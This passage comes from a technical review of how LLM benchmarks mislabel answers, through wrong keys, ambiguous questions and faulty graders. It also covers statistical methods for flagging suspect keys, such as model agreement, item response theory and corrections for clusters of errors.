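| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8% → 47% | 70 → 28 |
| Grok 4.1 | 8% → 43% | 83 → 47 |

Calibration error here is like ECE, but uses the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy instead of their average. Adding it to accuracy therefore gives an upper limit on mean confidence. For GPT-5.2, this limit rose from 77% to 80% after the revision, and for the other five models it changed by less than three points. The models were probably about as confident as before. Their calibration error fell mainly because the grader now marked right many confident answers of the kind it had previously marked wrong.

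The effect on the whole exam was smaller but still large, with GPT-5.2's score rising from 33% to 43% and its calibration error falling from 45 to 36. Dividing the gain on the whole exam by the gain on the revised items suggests that about a quarter of the questions had their wording or key changed. Most of the faults in the keys were plainly wrong answers, from 71% in chemistry to 97% in biology and medicine. In one medical item, the key placed the damage that caused an eye-muscle palsy in the reticular formation, a network of cells in the brainstem. The correct location was the midbrain, which contains the nucleus of the affected nerve.

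Models helped with the repair, which could bias the comparison of scores before and after it. Several models attempted each question eight times, and experts could take repeated failure as a reason to recheck the question. The revised set therefore probably contains too many items that models fail, which by itself lowers the "before" scores. Models also suggested new answers after being shown earlier model answers in the repair prompt. Experts made the final decisions, but unsure experts may lean towards an answer that several models share. To the extent that they do, the "after" scores measure agreement between models.

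This objection casts more doubt on the size of the gain than on the claim that many keys were wrong. Two independent teams of experts proposed each repair, and the models still failed about half of the revised items, so the new keys cannot simply be the models' answers. Other checks have also found many wrong keys. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, read 99 of the exam's physics questions closely and found 16 with a wrong or physically impossible answer. A 2025 audit by the research organisation FutureHouse, which Zhai and colleagues cite, estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong.

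Zhai and colleagues also tested whether a model's confidence can reveal a faulty item. They compared models' confidence on badly worded questions before and after the wording was fixed. Average confidence rose for every model, by between 1.8 and 11.1 points. Bad wording seems to lower confidence a little, which may keep some ambiguous items out of a list of confident errors.

In their abstract, Zhai and colleagues extend this finding to wrong keys, but the experiment did not include items where only the key was at fault. A wrong key could not have the same effect, because the model never sees the key. If the question is clear, the model is equally confident whether the key is right or wrong. Low confidence can help find badly worded questions, but confident errors are a better place to start looking for wrong keys.

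### Physics answers that experts graded again

HLE-Verified does not separate faults in the items from faults in the grading. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, did so for four sets of physics questions. They collected 250 questions on which the original grader had rejected the answers of GPT-5.6-Sol, one of OpenAI's strongest models. On HLE's physics questions and on PHYBench the model had failed up to five attempts, and on the other two sets it had one. Physics PhD students then decided whether each rejection was due to the question or key, the grader, or the model:

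| Question set | Rejected | Faulty question or key | Grader error | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

Only 12 of the 250 rejections (5%) were real mistakes by the model. Ansari and colleagues also give totals of 194, 95 and 19 out of 308 for all six question sets. The 250 cases are easier to interpret because, on the two additional sets, the reviewers read every question they had selected, whether or not the model had failed it, and could not identify grader errors.

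Some of the wrong keys are easy to recognise. The answer to one HLE item is a ratio of two quantities of the form 1 − cos θ. Neither quantity can be negative, so the ratio can't be either, but the key is −√2. The model answered 2 − √2, and the reviewer found a mistake in the last line of the arithmetic behind the key.

A few errors were real and recurred across attempts. In a later test on the remaining questions, one item asked for the sum of three symmetry factors from particle physics. GPT-5.6-Sol correctly found the factors, 48, 16 and 128, in all four attempts, but each time added their reciprocals instead of the factors themselves. Repeated sampling would have shown complete agreement on the wrong answer.

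The exact split is less certain than the table suggests. Two people reviewed 196 of the cases, and a third person decided the 56 on which they disagreed. In 34 of those 56, one reviewer blamed the item and the other blamed the grader. In the remaining 22, or 11% of the cases with two reviews, they disagreed about whether the model was at fault. Every reviewer also saw a preliminary review by an AI system, which may have biased both reviewers in the same direction.

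Yeadon and colleagues provide a partial check on the HLE figure. Of the 90 questions in their main study, they dropped 11 as ill-posed or ambiguous and corrected the key on 14 others, so about 28% were faulty. Ansari and colleagues found faults in at least 86 of 202 questions (43%). The two groups chose their questions differently, and Ansari's reviewers may have been stricter about missing assumptions. Both figures are many times the 3% that OpenAI estimated for SimpleQA.

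Ansari and colleagues did not measure confidence. Failing a question five times in a row is related to high confidence, but a model can give a different answer each time. GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy on HLE physics rose from 47 to 79% after their corrections, but the reviewers had removed faulty items only from among its failures, which automatically raises the score. CMT-Benchmark is a better test because experts reviewed all 50 of its questions, which cover the theory of solids and liquids. They found 30 faulty and repaired 29, and accuracy rose from 61 to 87%.

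### Ambiguous questions

An ambiguous question can produce a confident error even when the answer key is correct. For example, if a model can correctly answer either reading of such questions and responds to the intended one 70% of the time, it will fail 30% of them with full confidence.

Wei and colleagues found several faulty items in SimpleQA, despite its strict rules for writing questions. One question asked for the distance between two cities without specifying whether by road or by air. Another asked when an exhibition had shown John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, which happened in both 2014 and 2015. Reputable sources also contradict each other. Wikipedia and the History channel's website give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve, so a model that has learned one date contradicts an answer key based on the other.

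In technical subjects, the missing information is often a convention. One HLE question on metal fatigue depends on a maximum number of load cycles. The answer key uses ten million, but Yeadon and colleagues point out that one million is equally standard. A question in CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, asks for an energy without defining the units of spin, and two common definitions give results that differ by a factor of four. Gema and colleagues describe law questions in MMLU that are based on American law but don't state this, and an econometrics question that refers to a missing "equation 16".

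Some of these cases are hard to classify. If a question has a usual reading and an unusual one, a reviewer can blame the wording or blame the model for missing the obvious meaning. How well a second answer is supported matters more than which reading the question writer intended.

Haas and colleagues tried to remove such items from SimpleQA. After cutting the set to 1,218 questions for other reasons, they compared the keys with the cited web pages and with answers from models that could search the web. They removed 101 questions that were ambiguous or had conflicting sources, then 44 numerical questions where at least one source differed from the key by more than 5%. Together these are 12% of the 1,218 questions, four times the rate Wei and colleagues estimated for the original set.

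The higher rate partly reflects a broader definition of a fault. Selection may also have contributed. Haas and colleagues had repeatedly favored questions that three leading models all got wrong, which should raise the share of faulty items by Guo's formula. After the clean-up, they applied a similar filter, dropping 73 easy questions to keep the set difficult. Because 93% of the questions remained, this last filter can have raised the share of remaining faults by a factor of at most 1.07.

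### How graders reject correct replies

Even when the question is clear and the key is correct, the grader has to find the answer in the reply and decide whether it means the same as the key.

Graders that follow fixed rules have the most trouble with correct answers written differently from the key. PHYBench's grader, which measures how much two formulas differ, gave GPT-5.6-Sol zero points for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key was √6 P/18, which is the same quantity. PRISM-Physics's grader rejected a reply whose formulas matched the key except for details such as writing x(t) for x. Grader errors made up 71% of the rejections on PHYBench and 65% on PRISM-Physics. The share was 14% on UGPhysics, where a language model helps with the grading, and 4% on HLE physics, where a language model is the grader.

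Haas and colleagues found SimpleQA items that ask for a month and year but have a key that also includes the day, and others where the key is less precise than the question. They corrected the keys and told the grader to require only what the question asks for.

**Extraction failures.** Many programs extract the final answer from the reply and compare only that part. HLE-Verified instructs the model to put its answer in a marked box, and if there is no box, the extraction step takes the last number or conclusion. This can easily go wrong. A simple program would extract 1922 from the correct reply "The bridge opened in 1932, ten years after work began in 1922", and the results file would then contain a wrong year next to a high confidence. Since such failures depend on how a model writes, they can produce many confident errors for one model and none for another with the same knowledge.

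SimpleQA's original grading instructions require a number to match the key to its last significant figure. One model's answer for the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 was off by 46 in more than two million, and the grader marked it wrong. Haas and colleagues added an acceptable range to each numerical key. Small counts must still be exact, but most medium-sized quantities may be off by about 1% and very large ones by about 5%.

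Accepting a range for numerical answers was enough to raise Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5 to 58.4. The score combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on attempted ones. Because this model attempts nearly everything, the gain corresponds to about 20 answers, roughly a tenth of the 200 or so numerical questions. Whether the old grader was wrong about them depends on the purpose of the test. A model that gives 8,333 United Nations volunteers instead of 8,282 gets full credit with a range, since it hasn't invented a figure, even though it hasn't recalled the exact one.

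**Model graders.** A language model handles different wordings better, but its marks are less predictable. To find the original SimpleQA grader's weak points, Haas and colleagues had it mark each reply ten times with high randomness, then read the replies on which its marks differed most. Some were correct answers with extra information. In one, a model correctly named Sri Prakasa as governor of Assam in early 1949 but added the dates of his whole term. Haas and colleagues' new instructions direct the grader to consider only the part of a reply that answers the question.

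Refusals were also hard to grade. When asked how many years a character in the television series *Severance* had worked in his department, a model replied that the series never gives an exact number. The answer key lists 7. The grader was inconsistent about whether this reply was an attempt to answer. If it is graded as an attempt, a refusal becomes an error, and possibly a confident one if the model is sure that the information does not exist. A list of several guesses is similarly hard to grade. Under the new instructions, it counts as not attempted unless the model commits to one.

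The model graders' low false-rejection rates do not show that they are accurate overall, because Ansari and colleagues reviewed only rejected answers and could not see how often a grader had accepted a wrong one.

When an evaluation keeps its keys or marks secret, outsiders can't tell a wrong key from faulty grading. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 32% on CritPt's 70 problems in the official evaluation. Ansari's experts worked out their own answers to 56 of them, and the model scored 83% against those answers before any rewording of the questions. The choice of problems may explain part of the gap. Some of the rest must come from the keys or the grading, but CritPt publishes neither its answers nor its marks for individual questions.

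An answer key can be correct when someone writes it and wrong a few years later. SimpleQA requires answers that don't change over time, so an annotator could not ask who Meredith's partner is in *Grey's Anatomy*, but could ask who it is in season 13. Older evaluations had no such rule. Gema and colleagues found machine learning questions in MMLU that rest on outdated knowledge, and they warn that the accounting and law questions will become wrong when standards change. A model trained on old text still matches an outdated key, while a newer model's up-to-date answer is marked wrong, so better knowledge leads to more confident errors on these items.

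## What it means when several models contradict the answer key

Experts found most of the wrong keys described above by reading the items, which is slow. Comparing the key with other models' answers can quickly show which items to read first. If one confident model contradicts the key, either may be wrong. The key looks much more suspicious when fifteen models contradict it, unless they have all made the same mistake.

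### Items that almost every model misses

McGee, Smith and Cabrera (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used the simplest version of this check. They gave 15 models from four companies several statistics exams, which included 73 multiple-choice questions. Before scoring, they compared the key with the original exam materials for each question where at most one model had matched it. Two answers in the key were wrong, both for a high-school exam with 25 multiple-choice questions. One of these answers listed three sampling methods in the wrong order. The remaining questions they checked were difficult, depended on an image, or needed the result of an earlier question that the models had not seen.

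*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions, and the same rule produces a more mixed list there. On each of the ten hardest questions, at most one model was correct. One question had an obvious fault, an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Two referred to a document that the prompt did not include, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a disputed doctrine. The other five seem to be sound questions that the models got wrong. The right answer to two of these was "both" or "none", and models tend to choose a concrete option instead.

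Counting failures also misses many wrong keys. Suppose that eight of 15 models give the correct answer to a four-option question with a wrong key, and the other seven pick at random. In 56% of such cases, at least two of those seven will match the key, so the rule will not flag the question.

Confident learning, an earlier method published by Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang in 2021, looks for wrong labels with a single classifier. For each label, it sets a threshold equal to the average probability the classifier gives that label on the examples that carry it. If a photograph is labelled "wolf" but its probability for "husky" is above the husky threshold, the method counts it as a likely mislabelled husky. Separate thresholds allow for a classifier that is generally more confident about some labels than others. But the method needs labels that recur across many examples, whereas a name may be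 the answer to only one short item, and option B means something different in every question.

### Which models contradict the key

The method in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) requires only a table of responses, with a row for each model and a column for each item. It uses whether the strong models or the weak ones contradict the key, which a simple count leaves out.

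Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each item from such a table. Land and Bikel use a version with four parameters per item:

P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

- P is the probability that a model's answer matches the key.
- θ is the model's ability, on a scale where the average model is at 0 and the standard deviation is 1.
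- b is the item's difficulty, the ability at which P is halfway between c and d.
- a is its discrimination, which sets how steep the curve is.
- c is the floor, the value of P for a very weak model. With four options it is often near 25%.
- d is the ceiling, the value of P for an arbitrarily strong model.

On an item with a = 2, b = 0, c = 0.25 and d = 1, a weak model (θ = −2) matches the key 26% of the time, an average one 63%, and a strong one (θ = 2) 99%. If the key is wrong, weak models still guess and match it about a quarter of the time, but strong models give the true answer, which the grader marks wrong. The ceiling d is then close to 0, and the three probabilities become 25%, 13% and less than 1%. Because a is always positive, the curve falls as θ rises whenever d is lower than c.

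It might seem enough to fit the curve to each item and look for low values of d. But in Land and Bikel's data, 64% of the items had a fitted d of almost exactly 1 and another 151 had almost exactly 0, so d could not rank the items within either group. The fitting program can also settle on a poor solution. They therefore fitted each item twice more, once with d forced to 1 and once with d forced to 0, and compared how well the two curves explained the results:

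Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1).

Here ℓ is the average log-likelihood per model, which is higher when the curve gives more probability to what the models did. A positive Δℓ means the falling curve fits better, so the key is suspect.

An invented example shows what the comparison adds. Thirty models answer two items, with ten models each at abilities of −1, 0 and 1:

| Item | Weak models matching the key | Average | Strong | Total | Δℓ |
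|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, with a sound key | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 | −0.07 |
| Wrong key | 5 | 3 | 1 | 9 | +0.07 |

A count of failures treats the two items as identical, since 21 models contradict the key on each. The forced fits separate them.

Land and Bikel plot two real items like these. One is a difficult maths question with a correct key. More able models match that key more often, so the fit with d = 1 is better. The other comes from RewardBench 2, where a model has to pick the best of four replies to a request. Its key is wrong, and more able models match it less often. The ordinary fit gave this item a ceiling of 0.73, which is too high to attract attention, but the forced comparison flagged it.

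Wrong keys would distort estimates of the models' abilities by making strong models look weak, so Land and Bikel estimated abilities from 16,300 items on which the results agreed reasonably well with the models' overall ranking. They then held those estimates fixed while fitting all the items one at a time. They also left out 1,685 items on which every chat model had given the same answer, because such items contain no information about ability. All the chat models contradicted the key on 27 source items, which Land and Bikel read by hand. A count of failures is therefore still useful when every model contradicts the key.

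### How well the forced-ceiling test works

Land and Bikel used 114 models from 2023 to 2026 and 20,986 items from seven evaluations. They ranked the items by Δℓ and checked how many of the 200 most suspicious ones had a wrong key, leaving aside items with no objectively best answer. They did the same for several simpler rankings:

| Ranking | Wrong keys in the top 200 |
|---|---|
| Forced-ceiling comparison | 95.0% |
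| Disagreement with the key among the ten best models | 91.5% |
| Lowest d in the ordinary fit | 87.0% |
| Disagreement among all models, weighted by ability | 80.5% |
| Disagreement among all models | 73.5% |

Most of the improvement over a plain count comes from relying on the strongest models. The full method finds seven more wrong keys in 200 items, but its advantage depends on having many models. Of its top 100 items, 98% had wrong keys when it used all 114 models, 90% when it used 29, and 85% when it used 15. The ten-best rule did equally well with 15 models. With seven models, the full method's figure fell to 71%, slightly below that of the simpler rule.

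Of the 874 items with a positive Δℓ, 81% had a wrong key or no single best answer. So did 3% of the approximately 18,000 items that the test did not flag. That is roughly 550 faulty items, compared with about 700 among the flagged ones. A negative Δℓ is therefore weak evidence that an individual key is sound.

Most of the labels behind these percentages came from GPT-5.4. For each item, Land and Bikel showed it up to three justifications from strong models that agreed with the key and up to three from models that chose the main alternative, and asked it which side had the better reasoning. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models, but removing it left the ranking almost unchanged, so its own answers had little direct effect. It could still share a mistake with the other strong models. If they all make the same factual error, they contradict a correct key, the test flags the item, and GPT-5.4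 may confirm the flag. When Land and Bikel read the top-ranked items themselves, they found that GPT-5.4 had detected many real faults, though it sometimes accepted the key where neither answer was clearly better.

The mix of items is another reason for caution about short questions. In most of the seven evaluations, the task is to judge which reply to a user is better. Only 6,376 items are multiple-choice questions in maths and science, and they account for 32 of the 874 flags. The 95% therefore describes the test's performance on judgements about replies much more than on names, dates and numbers.

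Six of those 32 flags fell on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions for which two independent experts had to confirm each answer. Land and Bikel did not try to judge these six and counted all their keys as sound. On these questions, weak models answered almost at random while strong ones converged on the same plausible wrong option, so accuracy fell as model ability rose, just as it does when the key is wrong. Land and Bikel acknowledge that a response table is not enough to tell a wrong key from a mistake that strong models share.

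### Models that agree with wrong keys

Some models may have memorised wrong keys in MMLU. Wrong keys can therefore also reveal contamination, where a model saw an evaluation's answers in training. A model that often agrees with keys that strong models reject may be contaminated.

Land and Bikel compared how often six reward models agreed with the suspect keys on questions about which reply is better. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, which scores very well on RewardBench 2, agreed 78% of the time, while the others averaged 38%. Skywork's training data included 40 million pairs of replies drawn from public collections, which may overlap with the evaluations. Its developers may also have tuned it, directly or indirectly, to do well on those evaluations. Land and Bikel could not check either explanation because the training data is not public.

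Agreement with wrong keys doesn't prove contamination. A model may have learned the same bad rule that produced the key, for instance that the shorter reply is always better. Weak models also match wrong keys more often than strong ones because they make more mistakes, so a suspect model should be compared with others of similar ability. Skywork did not stand out on the maths and science questions, which is consistent with a cause specific to preference data.

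### Models share mistakes

Item response theory assumes that, once ability and the item's properties are known, one model's answer doesn't help predict another's. This assumption is doubtful because models are trained on much of the same text. Land and Bikel removed models with nearly identical results, but they accept that their 114 models are equivalent to fewer than 114 independent ones.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions from MMLU, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models picked wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more often. More accurate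 models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

Wrong keys can produce part of this result. When two models answer a question correctly but the key is wrong, the grader marks both wrong even though they gave the same answer. Suppose that 3% of four-option questions have wrong keys, that both models answer those questions correctly, and that their real errors match only by chance. If the grader marks both models wrong on 40% of all questions, they give the same answer on 38% of those. If it marks both wrong on only 10%, they give the same answer on 53% of those. Agreement therefore rises with accuracy, even though the models have no shared tendency to make the same mistakes. Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of MMLU questions are faulty in some way, so this effect could be considerable on the leaderboard that used MMLU.

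When several models contradict the answer key, a faulty key is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied rough numerical estimates by 15 small models. The errors of two different models had a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.91 for two answers from the same model. An audit found possible faults in 5.5% of the keys, but removing those items changed the models' average shared error by only about 5%.

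A standard formula shows what such a correlation does to a group of models. If n estimates have equal variance and a correlation of r between their errors, their average is as precise as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent estimates. At r = 0.59, fifteen models are worth about 1.6 independent ones, and no number of additional models can raise this above 1.7. Thirty answers from a single model, at r = 0.91, are worth 1.1.

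### Majority voting

The Colombian law questions show how shared errors affect a vote. When Manrique and colleagues took the most common answer among their 15 models, it was right on 84.3% of the questions. That beat the average model, which scored 75%, but not the best one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 90.5%. If 15 models with 75% accuracy had made their errors independently, on equally difficult questions, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time.

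If the official keys are sound, an analyst who replaced every key with the majority answer would thus have introduced 48 errors into 305 questions. That is far more wrong keys than one would expect in a set that legal experts had reviewed. Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and conclude that the models collectively have the necessary knowledge. The 98.4% figure is weak evidence for this, because at least one of 15 random guessers would be right on 98.7% of four-option questions.

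On questions that models got wrong, the failing models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. How far this exceeds chance depends on how it was calculated. If it is the rate at which pairs of failing models agreed, random choice among three wrong options would give 33%. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, the baseline is much higher. Two models choosing at random would average 67%, and a question that only one model missed would automatically score 100%. The 87% should therefore not be compared directly with Kim and colleagues' 60%.

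### Why some studies find far less overlap

Tan and colleagues reached the apparently opposite conclusion that self-consistent errors, wrong answers that a model repeats in all of its samples, are mostly specific to one model. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%.

Much of the difference comes from the denominator. Imagine two models that each get 300 of 1,000 questions wrong. If their errors are spread independently over the questions, both fail on 90. Suppose they give the same wrong answer on 54 of these. The overlap can then be any of the following:

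| Questions in the denominator | Number | Same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both models wrong | 90 | 60% |
| One particular model wrong | 300 | 18% |
| At least one model wrong | 510 | 11% |

Kim and colleagues used only the questions that both models got wrong, while Tan and colleagues used all the self-consistent errors of one model, Qwen. Of 1,000 such errors, 96 recurred in the larger Llama model. The 1,000 include questions that Llama answered correctly, where no shared error was possible, and questions on which Llama was wrong but its answers varied. If, hypothetically, Llama gave the same wrong answer every time on 200 of the 1,000 questions, the two models agreed on 48% of the questions where both were consistently wrong. Tan and colleagues' 9.6% and Kim and colleagues' 60% therefore need not conflict.

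The answer format also affects how often models agree by chance. In a four-option question, two wrong models have only three wrong answers to choose from. Tan and colleagues used free answers, where two unrelated guesses at a name or a number will rarely match, so even 96 shared errors in 1,000 are hard to attribute to chance. Free answers can still become less varied, though. When Althoubi switched on reasoning in two sizes of Qwen3, the number of different answers to questions with an open answer space fell to between 43 and 65% of the previous count. Asking the same questions with and without options would show how much of the gap between the studies is due to format.

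Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, provides a small comparison with newer models, using the same denominator as Kim and colleagues. GPT-4.1 and three Claude models answered 46 questions from GPQA Diamond many times each. For each pair, Ding counted the questions on which both models' most common answer was wrong:

| Model compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
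|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The expected values account for how often each model picked each letter when it was wrong, so a shared preference for one letter cannot explain the excess. Letter preference can create structure in the errors of many models, though *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) traced the largest such effect among 24 models to a single model. The result for Opus could be due to chance, and 10 out of 15 is compatible with a true rate from 38% to 88%.

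The models were also confident in these shared errors. On average, about 85% of GPT-4.1's samples and 78% of Claude's agreed on the wrong option. All four models failed six of the 46 questions. On one of these, every model answered D although the key was B. Ding suspects that some of the keys are wrong, so this experiment has the same ambiguity as the larger ones.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) adjusts for chance more thoroughly. The denominator of its measure includes every pair of answers in which at least one is wrong. The expected overlap for two models is based on how often all the other models choose the same wrong answer on each question. The measure is 0 when two models overlap as much as expected and 1 when they overlap as much as possible. It averaged roughly 0.14 for 38 models on ten evaluations.

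That low value measures the overlap between two models beyond what all models share. If every model picks the same plausible wrong option, the baseline rises and the adjusted overlap stays low. The adjustment is sensible for finding pairs of models that fail differently, but it removes the errors that all models share, which are the most dangerous kind when judging an answer key.

### Choosing models that differ

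Taking models from different companies does not reliably make a group more independent. In a fact-checking experiment, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that the errors of a Gemma model from Google and a Qwen model from Alibaba were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. On the Colombian law questions, Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5. Strong models resemble each other because they know many of the same things and apparently also because they share some errors.

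Measured differences between models are a better guide to whether they err independently than company names are. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested groups of models that judge other models' replies. Of the groups tested, those that mixed leading commercial models with open-weight ones gave the most independent information and the most accurate majority votes. The paper also proposes giving less weight to agreement between judges whose errors are correlated. Measuring that correlation requires a small set of items with trusted answers.

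Asking another model is usually still more informative than asking the same model again. In an image-reading task in *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026), a second call to GPT-6.1 gave a different answer on 4 of the 23 items it had got wrong. Comparison with another model exposed 14 of those errors, but it also flagged more items overall. When both checks flagged the same share of items, the gap narrowed to 6 errors for the second call and 9 for the other model.

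### What agreement can establish

Agreement among models is stronger evidence against the key when models rarely make the same mistake on correctly keyed items. Suppose that 3% of keys are wrong, and that four strong models all give the true answer on 80% of the items with wrong keys. If each model fails independently on 10% of the correctly keyed items and chooses evenly among three wrong options, all four will give the same wrong answer on about four in a million of those items. Under these assumptions, when all four give the same answer and it contradicts the key, the key is almost certainly wrong.

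Let s be the share of sound items on which all four models give the same wrong answer. The probability that a key is wrong, given that all four contradict it with the same answer, is

(0.03 × 0.8) / (0.03 × 0.8 + 0.97 × s).

| Shared errors on sound items (s) | Probability that the key is wrong |
|---|---|
| 4 in a million | over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 83% |
| 1% | 71% |
| 3% | 45% |

Adding models helps only to the extent that it lowers s. If the shared errors come from a mistake in text that every developer trains on, any added model will repeat it, and the probability will hardly change.

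s varies by subject. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different developers gave the same answer and were marked wrong on 6 of 198 GPQA questions and on none of 530 maths problems. On two of the six, the grader rejected a correct answer because of its format. On another, all the models reported an energy of 1,900 kilojoules per mole, while the key gave the same quantity per gram. The paper counts this as a shared error, but if the question did not specify the unit, the item is at least partly at fault. The rate of real shared errors is therefore about 2% on these science questions and probably below 0.6% on the maths problems. If wrong keys are equally common in both subjects, a unanimous contradiction is stronger evidence against a maths key than against a science key.

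When several models give the same answer and it contradicts the key, their agreement can justify checking the item early and gives the reviewer a specific alternative to check. It isn't enough to justify changing the key, because the models' responses can look the same whether the key is wrong or the models share an error. Telling which is wrong takes evidence from outside the models, such as a derivation, an original document or an experiment.

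## Testing and explaining clusters of errors

Comparing models helps with one suspicious item at a time. In a whole list of confident errors, some will look alike. For example, eight might ask when a town was founded, or six might have a film director as the answer. An error cluster is a group of items that share a feature and that the model gets wrong more often than the rest. A single cause may explain the whole cluster. But people also find patterns in random lists, so the analyst should first work out how often chance alone would produce such a group.

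### Comparing a group with chance

Take a model that has made 60 confident errors on 2,000 items, a rate of 3%. Forty of the items ask for the founding date of a town. If the errors had nothing to do with topic, this group should contain 40 × 0.03 = 1.2 of them, but it contains eight. The binomial distribution gives the probability of eight or more:

P(X ≥ 8) = Σ C(40, k) × 0.03^k × 0.97^(40 − k) ≈ 0.00002,

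where k runs from 8 to 40. That is about 2 in 100,000. (The hypergeometric distribution, which allows for the fact that there are exactly 60 errors to go round, gives 1.5 in 100,000.)

The analyst probably looked at other groups as well. If the 2,000 items fall into 50 groups of 40, any of them could have stood out. The simplest way to account for this is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the probability by 50. The result is 1 in 1,000, which is still too small to attribute to chance. Weaker clusters are harder to distinguish from chance. The probability that a given group has four or more errors is 3%, which many analysts would call significant, but in about four out of five evaluations with no real cluster, at least one of the 50 groups would have that many.

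Bonferroni is strict when there are many groups. A common alternative is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the groups by probability, smallest first, and compares the probability at rank r with a limit of q × r / L. Here L is the number of groups and q is the share of false findings the analyst will tolerate. The procedure accepts every group up to the last one whose probability is within its limit. With 50 groups and a q of 10%, the limit is 0.002 for the first group and 0.004 for the second.

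The choice of denominator can matter more than the choice of correction. The denominator should count only confident answers, since only those can be confident errors. If the model was confident on 1,000 of the 2,000 items, including all 40 founding dates, the error rate is 60 in 1,000, or 6%. At that rate, the expected number of errors among the founding dates is 2.4. The probability of eight or more is 0.2%, and multiplying by 50 gives 11%, so the same eight errors are no longer remarkable.

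### Groups drawn around their errors

These calculations assume that the analyst defined the groups without looking at the errors. Usually, the analyst first reads the 60 errors, sees that several concern towns in the Andes, and then defines the group as "towns in the Andes". The number of groups examined is then impossible to count, rather than 50, because it includes every feature that the analyst might have noticed.

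Adjusting a cluster's boundary after seeing the errors can make the cluster look less likely to be due to chance. At a 3% error rate, the probability of three or more errors among 40 items is 12%. If the analyst narrows the cluster's description until 20 of the correctly answered items drop out, the probability of three or more errors among the remaining 20 is 2%, even though the model's answers are the same.

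An analyst can avoid testing a pattern on the same errors that suggested it by holding out half the items. Before looking at any errors, the analyst splits the items at random into two halves, uses the first to find a pattern, writes down an exact definition of the group, and only then counts the group's errors in the second. If 20 of the founding-date items are in the second half, the expected number of errors among them by chance is 0.6, and three or more would occur only 2% of the time. Because only one group is tested, no further correction is necessary. The drawback is a smaller sample. Even if the model's true error rate on founding dates is 20%, those 20 items will include three or more errors only 79% of the time.

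Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, show how much a pattern can shrink between two halves of the data. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on LongBench v2, a set of questions about long documents, and compared its error rates on questions with and without each of 34 features. In the first half, 20 features showed a difference of at least ten percentage points. The most striking difference was for questions whose text was dense with names, which had an error rate 36 points lower than the others. For a single feature tested alone, the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance was 0.8%, but correcting for all 34 features raised it to 28%. In the second half, the difference was 5 points.

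Their own procedure, JANUS, sets its threshold with decoys, which it makes by shuffling each feature's yes/no labels among the questions so that any remaining link with the errors is accidental. It then compares the real differences with the shuffled ones. When they shuffled the errors so that no pattern could be real, JANUS reported at least one pattern in 3 to 9% of trials, even after the held-out check. Benjamini–Hochberg with the same check did so in about 1.5% of trials, so it is the better default.

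A failed check on held-out items is weak evidence that a pattern is false. In simulations with 150 or 160 questions, JANUS confirmed a real 15-point difference less than 10% of the time. The difference had to be about 36 points for JANUS to confirm it 80% of the time.

### Near-duplicate items

The eight errors in the first example may come from eight versions of one question, with the same template and underlying fact. A model that has the fact wrong will fail all eight, but the binomial calculation counts these errors as eight separate coincidences.

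Suppose that the 2,000 items are 250 templates with eight versions each, and that the model always gets all versions of a template right or all of them wrong. Sixty errors then amount to seven or eight failed templates, or 3% of templates. A group of 40 items contains five templates, and the chance that at least one of them fails is 1 − 0.97⁵, or 14%. About seven of 50 groups should therefore have at least eight errors, even though the chance for any one group would be only about 2 in 100,000 if errors on individual items were independent.

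Most families of items fall between this extreme and full independence. The last section's formula for models with correlated errors works for them too. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the version for many families, which divides the number of items by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the average number of items per family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. At ρ = 0.9, eight versions of a question are worth 1.1 independent ones. Even a weak correlation matters in large families. If results on SimpleQA's 119 questions about the founding of Colombian municipalities had a correlation of only 0.1, the questions would be worth about nine independent ones.

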